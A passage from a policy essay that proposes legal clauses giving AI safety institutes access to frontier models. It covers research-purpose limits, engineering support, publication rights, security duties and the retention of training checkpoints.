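| Publication | 30 days for the developer to identify trade secrets, then a decision by the institute, with a right of appeal | Developers can delay or remove unwelcome findings |
| Security | Structured access by default, weights only where a method needs them, and outside inspection of the institute | Institutes have had security failures of their own |

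The research purpose needs limits, or an institute could demand almost anything in the name of alignment. An independent panel could approve each project after asking whether an open-weight model would do instead. For the probe study, the panel might tell the researchers to develop the method on an open model and use the closed one only for the final experiments. A substitute for the checkpoint study would be much harder to find, since the aim is to explain what happened in a particular training run.

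Engineering support is the hardest clause to enforce. A law can require an engineer to spend 100 hours on a project, but it can't easily make them volunteer useful ideas. Paying the developer for the time would remove one source of resentment. The EU's AI Office wants experts' input on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. If this means evaluators would work inside a developer, they could ask questions in person and depend less on formal requests.

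The publication clause should protect an institute's right to publish its conclusions as well as its data. Readers can't fully check the main estimate in METR's assessment of Anthropic without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. In such cases, the clause could let an institute report how strongly the evidence supports a finding, even when it has to leave out the evidence.

The security clause should bind the institute as well as the developer. A statute could require an institute to pause its riskiest work after any serious breach, as the AI Security Institute did voluntarily in 2026. It could also let the developer suspend access until an outside inspector was satisfied.

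The Tony Blair Institute recommended leaving technical details, including how model access works, to delegated rules, which a government can change more easily than an act of Parliament. That makes sense for the spacing of checkpoints or the number of engineering hours, since training methods change quickly. But the research purpose and the right to publish belong in the act itself, where a minister under pressure from developers or a foreign government couldn't quietly remove them.

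A government that isn't ready to pass all seven clauses should start with the retention clause. It can later add a right to fine-tune models or publish findings, but it can't recover checkpoints that developers have already deleted.
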